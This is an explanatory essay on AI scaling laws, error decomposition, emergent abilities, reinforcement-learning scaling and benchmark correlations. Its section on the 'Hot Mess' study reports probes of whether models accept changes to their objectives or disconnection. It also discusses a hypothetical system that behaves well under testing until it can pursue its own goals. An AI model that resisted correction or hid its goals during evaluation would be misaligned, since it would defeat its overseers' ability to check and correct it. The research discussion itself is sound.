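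An exponent of 1 shows very little about a learner, even where it holds, because a thermometer that averages its readings has the same exponent. Nikolaou and colleagues also found that opposite processes can produce similar exponents. They measured the effective rank of each network's learning, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which training changes the network's predictions. Widening the network increased the effective rank and adding data to a small network reduced it, although the performance curves had nearly the same slope.

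A model with a steep slope can still be a poor learner. In the variance-limited regime, each doubling of the data halves the gap between a 1,000-parameter network's loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data. A large language model with a data exponent of 0.37 needs 6.5 times the data to halve its data term. But the small network's loss would still be high with unlimited data, because it has too few parameters to do better. Bahri and colleagues think that real training is usually closer to their other regime, in which the exponent depends on the structure of the data. Fits to Chinchilla's runs are consistent with that, since they give data exponents of 0.28 to 0.45, well below the variance-limited exponent of 1.

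### Repeated answers from one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the decomposition to repeated answers. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They count consistent failures as bias and inconsistent ones as variance. They define error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error, and choose questions with definite answers so they can treat the noise as zero.

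A multiple-choice question illustrates what the ratio measures. Each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, scored by squared error. Suppose the model picks either the right option or one particular wrong option.

| Chance of the right answer | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
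| 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In this special case, error-incoherence equals the chance of a right answer. A model that is nearly always right therefore scores as highly incoherent, because its few errors are departures from its usual answer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. The experiments date from summer 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set. They also asked the Claude and OpenAI models for a probability for every option, so that the responses could show uncertainty instead of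 a guess.

In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a reported fault in real software, and Hägele and colleagues measured which of the software's tests its code passed. They also asked questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. Some of these were open-ended and had no right answer to measure bias against, so they converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured only how much they varied. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

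Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average. The most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher in every setting for questions with longer reasoning or, in SWE-bench, more actions. For Qwen3 on GPQA, both the level of error-incoherence and how steeply it rose with reasoning length were almost the same for models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

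Questions that take longer to answer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter half.

Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy, and they slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made answers inconsistent, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. A model may instead reason for longer when it is already unsure, which would make length a symptom of the inconsistency rather than its cause. The budget experiment can't settle this because the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

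### What happened as models grew

The relation between model size and error-incoherence was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty, and gave them to Qwen3 models of different sizes. Performance improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

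Separate scaling laws for bias and variance explain how this can happen. Suppose squared bias falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−u), and variance as N^(−v). Then

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{squared bias}} \propto N^{\,u-v}.$$

If u is larger than v, variance makes up a growing share of the error, even as both parts shrink towards zero. In the Qwen3 results, u was similar at every level of difficulty, but v was much smaller for hard questions and fell below u in the hardest group.

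Hägele and colleagues studied this in a controlled setting by training transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was a bowl curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. The transformers received the current position as a string of digits and learned to predict the next step. The loss on these predictions closely followed a power law in model size.

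Each transformer then had to follow its own predicted steps from several starting points. Here, bias measured how far the results were from the lowest point on average, and variance measured how widely they scattered. Both were lower in larger transformers, but bias fell much faster than variance. Error-incoherence rose with each step, although it levelled off in small models once they lost the path and got stuck. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

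They also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked the same list by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the respondents judged coherence in the everyday sense, and there is no reason to expect their rankings to match a ratio of variance to error.

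The variance of an average of n independent answers is 1/n of the variance of one answer, while the bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in ensembles of up to 32 answers. As predicted, variance was inversely proportional to ensemble size and bias did not change. They point out that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo one action to try another.

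### The ratio and the argument about goals

Critics objected that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets better in every respect. For example, if total error falls from 40% to 10% while variance's share of it rises from 50% to 80%, the error due to variance still falls from 20% to 8%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 40 points | 10 points | down 75% |
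| Squared bias | 20 points | 2 points | down 90% |
| Variance | 20 points | 8 points | down 60% |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 80% | up |

The improved model counts as more incoherent than the old one, even though it varies less. Its remaining errors are also easier to remove. Averaging eight answers would cut its error from 10 points to 3, while the old model's error would fall only from 40 to 22.5. The critics added that a broken model counts as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer.

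Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, who had proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, accepted the point about the broken model but replied that the ratio is meant to describe what a model's failures are like, regardless of how many there are. If failures are mostly variance, a model that pursues an unwanted goal once is less likely to pursue the same goal the next time, which Sohl-Dickstein considers much safer. The team revised its blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the share of variance in the error, not how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

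Another objection was that the result on reasoning length is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are random. This argument is circular because it assumes that mistakes are random, when a model can make the same mistake every time. In the multiple-choice table above, error-incoherence falls as the chance of success falls. The finding that incoherence rises on harder questions is therefore a real result about these models.

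It is less certain why longer answers vary more. One critic accepted that comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but suggested that more wrong answers may have a plausible long argument than a plausible short one. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model.

The evidence on size is mixed, and critics objected that the paper's abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. One critic found that in a second open family, Google's Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein interpreted the relationship as complex and said that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as inconsistent in their revised summary.

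The critics' most serious complaint was that the paper draws conclusions about goals from exam answers. It concludes that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. But a small transformer that misses the minimum of a bowl-shaped function lacks ability, and its bias isn't evidence that it has a different goal. A system that behaved well under testing until it had a chance to pursue its own goals would show little bias before then.

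Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. This is true by definition, but it applies only if someone measures the system's behaviour in a situation where it misbehaves, and the experiments did not include one. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that scaling laws have often extrapolated from toy systems to intelligent ones, so measured trends in bias and variance should predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. However, most of the scaling laws that have extrapolated this way describe loss. The trends in bias and variance come from a few model families and one toy problem, and their direction changes with the difficulty of the questions.

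The paper itself contains a reason not to extrapolate too far. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people wanted. More capable models may reduce both the variance and the first deviation. If the objective is wrong, however, the second deviation remains and eventually dominates the error. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals.

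### Coveney and Succi's wall

Other researchers treat persistent errors as evidence that language models can't become reliable at all. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge the models by the standards of computer simulation, where scientists know how quickly errors shrink with more computing time. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, the error is proportional to the number of samples raised to the power −1/2. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much computation, which scientists already consider a lot.

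For language models they use the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, rounded up to a generous 0.1, and write the error as

$$\epsilon = \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-0.1},$$

where N is the amount of a resource and N_c a constant. A tenfold reduction in error then takes 10^(1/0.1), or 10^10, times the resource. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, it takes 10^20 times. Coveney and Succi conclude that raising language models to the reliability that science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

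They acknowledge that an exponent of 0.1 is good compared with that of methods that divide space into a grid, which get worse as the number of dimensions rises. An ordinary grid method would have an exponent below 0.1 in any problem with more than 20 dimensions, and they count 1,000 dimensions in a text of 100 ten-letter words. But they consider the resources required far too great in absolute terms.

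Coveney and Succi trace the small exponents to the way transformers learn. If a network's inputs follow a bell curve and its layers are non-linear, its outputs do not follow one, and they think the ability to learn depends on this. In complex systems, such non-bell-curve distributions often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common, so reaching a given accuracy takes far more samples. Coveney and Succi call the result "resilience of uncertainty" and expect it to make errors accumulate. They add that larger datasets contain more chance correlations.

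This explanation is weak. Coveney and Succi concede that an output can depart from a bell curve without having heavy tails, and their worked example uses a function whose outputs all lie between −1 and 1. They do not derive 0.1 or any other exponent from the tails. To illustrate the effect of heavy tails, they calculate that one heavy-tailed distribution, cut off at 100, requires 10,000 times as many samples as a bell curve. But they omit a fourth root that is part of their own definition. Including it reduces the factor to about 10.

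More seriously, the resource estimate treats loss as if it were the error of a simulation, which Coveney and Succi admit is "not entirely correct". A simulation with no error has found the right answer, but zero loss isn't the goal for a language model. They also note that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often has no consequences, especially in the middle of a chain of reasoning that the model can still revise. If so, the factor of 10^10 is the increase in resources needed to reduce loss tenfold, not the increase needed to make a tenth as many scientific mistakes. They expect the difference to disappear when language models have to do quantitative work, but they offer no measurements of how such mistakes fall with scale.

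The formula also has no floor. If the floor were 1.7 nats per token, no amount of compute could cut a loss of 2.0 tenfold. Under the one-sixth law, cutting the loss above that floor tenfold takes about a million times the compute, which is still a large increase but 14 orders of magnitude less than 10^20.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a direct test of the claim about reliability, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician or from a language model that is usually wrong.

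In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers have since been withdrawn over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Anthropic used AI to produce a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the writer of the post compiled the code. If errors accumulated unchecked, as Coveney and Succi predict, no proof of that length could be valid.

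A reader still has to check that the Lean code states the theorem the paper claims. Xena gives a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture covers only one of the paper's corollaries, not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main result.

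These proofs show that systems built on language models can meet the strictest standard of reliability in any science, without anything like a 10^10-fold increase in resources. The checker is only partly responsible for this, because AI has also become good at proving theorems informally, as *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Coveney and Succi could reply that their argument concerns only language models, and they do exclude reasoning models from it. They doubt that systems of several AI agents would escape the problem, but they also suggest a more productive approach, in which a language model proposes the next step and other components evaluate it. Proof checkers are used in a similar way. In such a system, the language model's loss alone is a poor guide to the reliability of the whole.

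### How a checker makes variance useful

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, and a checker recognises a correct solution. The probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a 5% chance per try:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Every 45 additional tries cut the remaining chance of failure by a factor of ten. Under Coveney and Succi's formula, a tenfold reduction would require 10^10 times the resources.

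Repeated tries help only because the model's errors vary. Another model might also solve 5% of problems on each try, but always the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to each of the others. After 100 tries it would still have solved only 5%. A benchmark that allows only one try would give both models the same score.

Real problems lie between these extremes, and their difficulty varies. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the share of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(α−1) when p is small, the share still unsolved after k tries falls as k^(−α) when k is large. For example, when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, α is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). The chance that any single problem is still unsolved falls exponentially with k, but the average over many problems follows a power law because the hardest problems make up a growing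 share of those left.

Training can also reduce variance while increasing bias. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning may raise the success rate on one try while lowering the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training makes it always solve one and never the other. Its average success rate on one try rises from 10% to 50%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 256 tries falls from almost 100% to 50%. Whether the model has become more capable depends on whether a checker is available to pick out a correct answer from many tries.

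### Where no checker exists

At a 5% success rate, a hundred tries yield about five correct answers and 95 wrong ones, and without a checker there is no way to tell which are correct. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that more samples raise the chance that a good candidate appears, but picking it out takes separate information about quality.

When a task's answers can't be verified, the usual substitute is a majority vote, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the methods for such tasks. If the wrong answers are all different, the correct answer wins with only 5% of the votes. But if one wrong answer gets 20%, it wins instead, and more samples only make that result more certain, because voting removes variance but not bias.

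Another substitute is a second model trained to judge answers. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the accuracy of both voting and selection by such models levels off well below the share of problems for which some sample is correct. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), raising the number of samples from 8 to 16 on a set of hard problems increased the share with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share for which the selected answer was correct stayed at about 38%.

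A checker has to be more reliable on harder problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right once in 1,000 tries, only 9% are. People are most tempted to use repeated sampling on problems that a model rarely solves, where a slightly unreliable checker does the most damage.

Mathematics has a nearly ideal checker, while software has tests that catch only some faults. In much of science, the only checker is an experiment. Coveney and Succi point out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, produces valuable hypotheses but generally doesn't replace measuring the structure. A laboratory can test a few such predictions for each protein, but perhaps not a hundred.

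Many other tasks have no checker when the answer is needed. Nobody can verify a long-range forecast on the day it is made, and people disagree about what makes an essay good or a research question worth asking. Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a definition captures the idea a mathematician had in mind. If a mistake is irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, a checker that finds it afterwards is too late. On tasks like these, a model has to be right on the first try, so variance in its answers only adds to its error.

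## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

Kaplan and colleagues left open how a lower loss affects performance on tasks. Developers want to know this before they pay for a large training run, and they usually estimate it in two steps. They first use a scaling law fitted to small models to predict the loss of a larger one. They then convert that loss into a test score, using a curve fitted to models whose loss and score they have already measured.

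### Forecasting a score in two stages

A model that knows nothing about a multiple-choice exam still gets the score of random guessing, and no model can score above 100%. The curve from loss to score is therefore usually S-shaped. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses a sigmoid, which one can write as

$$S = d + \frac{c}{1+e^{\gamma(L-l)}}.$$

S is the score, L the loss, d the score from guessing and d + c the highest attainable score. The score is halfway between these limits when the loss equals l, and γ sets how steeply the score rises there as the loss falls.

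For example, an exam with four options per question has d = 25% and c = 75%. In the table below, l = 2.0 and γ = 20, and the compute column is calculated from the one-sixth law with a floor of 1.7.

| Loss | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1× | 26% |
| 2.1 | 3.8× | 34% |
| 2.0 | 21× | 63% |
| 1.9 | 244× | 91% |
| 1.8 | 15,625× | 99% |

Even on a single exam, the same percentage fall in loss can produce different gains in score. The loss falls by about 5% with each row of the table, but the score rises by 8 points at either end and by 29 in the middle.

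Predicting loss from compute assumes that the exponent and floor still hold beyond the fitted range. Predicting scores from loss adds two assumptions, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) spells out. The first is that the average loss contains enough information to predict the score on every task, and the second is that the relation is a logistic curve like the one above. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, suppose two models are tested on equal amounts of prose and code. One has a loss of 2.8 on prose and 1.2 on code, and the other has 3.0 on prose and 1.0 on code. Both average 2.0, but the second is probably better at programming.

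Small models are also nearly useless for fitting the S-curve, because most of them score no better than guessing. When L is far above l, the formula reduces to

$$S - d \approx c\,e^{\gamma l}\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

Only the product of c and e^(γl) affects the score there, so a low ceiling that models will reach soon looks the same as a high one that they will reach much later. Sampling noise makes this worse, because on 1,000 questions a score near 25% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is about how far the top row of the table is above guessing. *Densing Law of LLMs* solves the problem by adding larger, openly available models to the fit, which assumes that models from other developers, trained on other text, lie on the same curve.

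Some developers compare designs by loss, without converting it to task performance. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes using the loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, such as worked solutions to graduate-level science problems, to guide pretraining (the stage of learning to predict text). Accuracy can mislead at this stage, because a small model may have learned an answer but not how a multiple-choice question works, or may fail because it breaks a formatting rule. When developers measure loss, the model also predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. This makes designs easier to compare, but in use the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes.

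### Fifty steps in a row

The effect of those mistakes can be large. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the chance of success is p^n. For 50 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average errors per attempt | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
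| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

When accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the model goes from almost always failing the task to usually succeeding. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, the chance of completing all n steps is roughly e^(−nε), so it becomes substantial once ε falls to about 1/n, which happens later for longer tasks.

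Compounding alone doesn't make the change sudden as compute increases. If the error rate per step fell as slowly as excess loss does under the one-sixth law, cutting it from 10% to 1% would take a million times the compute. A jump within a tenfold increase in compute requires errors on that task to fall much faster than the average loss.

Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification. A model that corrects its mistakes has a higher success rate than p^n, and one whose reasoning becomes less coherent as it goes on has a lower one.

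### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 operations.

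Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. Wei and colleagues concluded that tasks current models fail are prime candidates for future emergence. This prediction is hard to refute, because the ability could always appear in a larger model.

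They anticipated part of the objection. A metric that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can hide gradual progress, and on six of the tasks they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on some classification tasks, where the model only has to pick one option and doesn't have to get a long string right.

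Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look abrupt. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, it gets a five-token answer entirely right with probability p^5, which can rise steeply while p improves smoothly. They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and accuracy rose sharply for the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

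They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also made image-processing networks appear to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker than the argument for it. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four GPT-3 models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, so their results can't show much about what happens between those sizes. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), denies that emergence disappeared in the arithmetic cases and questions token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 5,678, then 5,679 and 9,678 each have one wrong digit, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 4,000.

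Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object to smooth metrics for multiple choice, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and lower is better. With four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues want a metric that reflects the ability to tell right options from wrong ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear when the loss passes a tipping point, even under continuous metrics.

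On this view, the unexpected jump in task performance comes at a particular loss rather than a particular scale. If this is right, a developer who can predict a model's loss still can't tell from weaker models at what loss the jump will come.

Choosing a smoother metric also doesn't change what people need from a model. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. On such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and it does jump. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the result of Schaeffer and colleagues as evidence that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. That requires accurately converting the smooth metric into the score people care about. If a forecaster expects 98% accuracy per step, give or take one point, the forecast success rate on a 50-step task ranges from 22% to 61%.

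### How often a clear trend exists

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow loss in a simple way. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the score was close to a linear function of a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell. On the rest, scores rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or improved abruptly.

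The 39% figure counts only straight-line relationships, so it understates how often the two-stage method could work. Lourie and colleagues describe the abrupt cases as sigmoid, the shape the method normally assumes. But knowing the shape is little help to a forecaster whose models all fall on the flat lower end of the curve.

They also found that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a conclusion. Models trained on different collections need to be compared on the same validation text, and there is no obvious choice. The table shows whether training on C4, a collection of web pages, or RedPajama, a mixture of sources, appears to give better scores at a given loss.

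| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code in 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

Both columns use the same models and scores, and only the measured losses differ. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes program code. Models trained on it predict code well without being better at conversation, so their scores look low when plotted against code loss.

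Small differences in set-up mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on tasks both teams had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other. The teams had used different network designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. A missing trend can therefore come from the experiment's design. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may remove some of these difficulties, and that the two projects may share biases they missed.

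### Models with equal loss

Lourie and colleagues also cite several studies that support the link. When one model has more parameters and another was trained on more text, but both reach the same loss, they tend to get the same scores. Loss therefore captures most of what size and data contribute to performance, so a developer forecasting performance can often ignore how a model reached its loss.

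However, the regularity does not show how steeply scores rise as loss falls. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that accuracy may not move above chance until the loss reaches some level. Two models that are both guessing will score about the same even if their losses differ. Models with equal loss may also score differently if their training texts differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that different mixtures of training data can produce different task performance from the same compute.

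All of this evidence concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text.

### Scores that rise while loss stays put

Most current systems also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This can raise test scores while the loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse, so the model can land above the curve that relates score to loss in base models.

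Longer reasoning at the time of use can change a model's score greatly without changing its loss, because the parameters stay the same whether the model reasons for 100 tokens or 100,000. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at use time as three separate ways to scale. The number of reasoning tokens doesn't determine the score either. When Meta penalised long reasoning during training, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

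A two-stage forecast for a base model will therefore be too low for the system that people eventually use. The base model's loss is still relevant. Wei and colleagues reported that prompting LaMDA to reason step by step helped only when training had used at least about 10^23 operations, so the benefit of reasoning at use time also depended on scale.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give the best evidence that the link survives reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. The share of puzzles solved followed

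$$R = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref}\right),$$

where L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. At 10^20 operations of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss ranked the models by score almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in size. It had predicted their scores less well before reinforcement learning began. Models that had seen more text also improved faster.

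A test of a billion-parameter language model on mathematics showed the same pattern. In each case, though, the models had learned from the same kind of text and gone through the same later training. The result shows that a lower loss is a better starting point, but it doesn't show that a single curve relates loss to score across laboratories.

Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly teaches a model to do reliably what the base model already does occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this view and its main evidence, which is that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many tries. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes from synthetic tasks that later training produces genuine improvements only where pretraining has taught the basic skills.

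In one exception, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved. Success on one try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. The model need not have learned a new strategy to make these gains. If a strategy it already had worked once in 10,000 tries, it would succeed within 1,024 tries only about 10% of the time, and training that raised the rate to once in 100 would make success almost certain.

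### Fits for reinforcement-learning compute

Since 2025, researchers have fitted scaling curves to reinforcement learning itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time, mostly on mathematics problems, and fitted

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}.$$

R is the success rate, R₀ its starting value and A its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets the steepness. R follows another S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a power law to the failure rate in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their exponent grows with model size but levels off above about 32 billion parameters.

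| Study | Form of the curve | Range | Test beyond the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | S-curve with a ceiling | One 8-billion-parameter model, up to 100,000 chip-hours | Fitted to 50,000 hours, run to 100,000 |
| Tan and colleagues | Power law for failures, no floor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Fitted up to 32 billion, tested at 72 billion |
| Shen and colleagues | Straight line in log compute | Chess models, 10^16 to 10^20 operations | Predicted runs left out of the fit |
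| Cheng and colleagues | S-curve and straight line compared | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters, 200 training steps | Run to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute |

The predictions were mostly good, but the curves imply different long-run results. If the curve for the failure rate has no floor, the rate eventually falls toward zero. The S-curve of Khatri and colleagues has a ceiling of 0.61 for their best method on the 8-billion-parameter model, so about 39% of attempts at similar problems would still fail after unlimited training. A straight line must eventually stop fitting, since no score can exceed 100%. Microsoft AI reports straight-line gains over thousands of training steps, but its model already scores 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and can gain at most three more points there.

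Tests at twice the compute can hardly distinguish an S-curve from a straight line. If the S-curve has B = 1 and the line touches it at the midpoint, both predict 67% of the total gain after compute doubles from the midpoint. After a tenfold increase, the S-curve predicts 91% and the line 108%. Cheng and colleagues found the two forms nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

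A fitted ceiling depends on decisions about how to train, so it isn't a limit on what language models can do. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision. Allowing longer answers and using a larger model each raised it too. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeated runs, so these were real changes.

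Most of these forecasts also concern problems like those in training. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on problems held out from the training collection, though they saw related gains on a separate mathematics contest. Tan and colleagues found steady improvement on other mathematics tests, marginal gains in code and science, and declines on logic puzzles for the larger models. Cheng and colleagues got less reliable forecasts for coding and planning than for mathematics. When they trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

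## Shared variance across benchmarks and the general factor

Cheng and colleagues found that the same training can move two models' scores in opposite directions, which a single general ability would not predict. Across models from many developers, though, scores on different tests rise and fall together, even more closely than people's scores do. This pattern is the main evidence that language models have one general ability rather than a collection of separate skills.

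### From correlations to a factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, including tests that seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single variable, g or general intelligence, contributed to all the scores. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in nearly every battery of mental tests, but they still dispute the explanation.

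To measure such a pattern, researchers first standardise the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation r between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 if everyone has the same standardised score on both tests, and 0 if high scores on one go with neither higher nor lower scores on the other.

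Principal component analysis condenses many tests into a few weighted sums. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most across the test-takers, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Its variance divided by the number of tests, K, is the share of variance it explains. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, all the weights are equal and the share is

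$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

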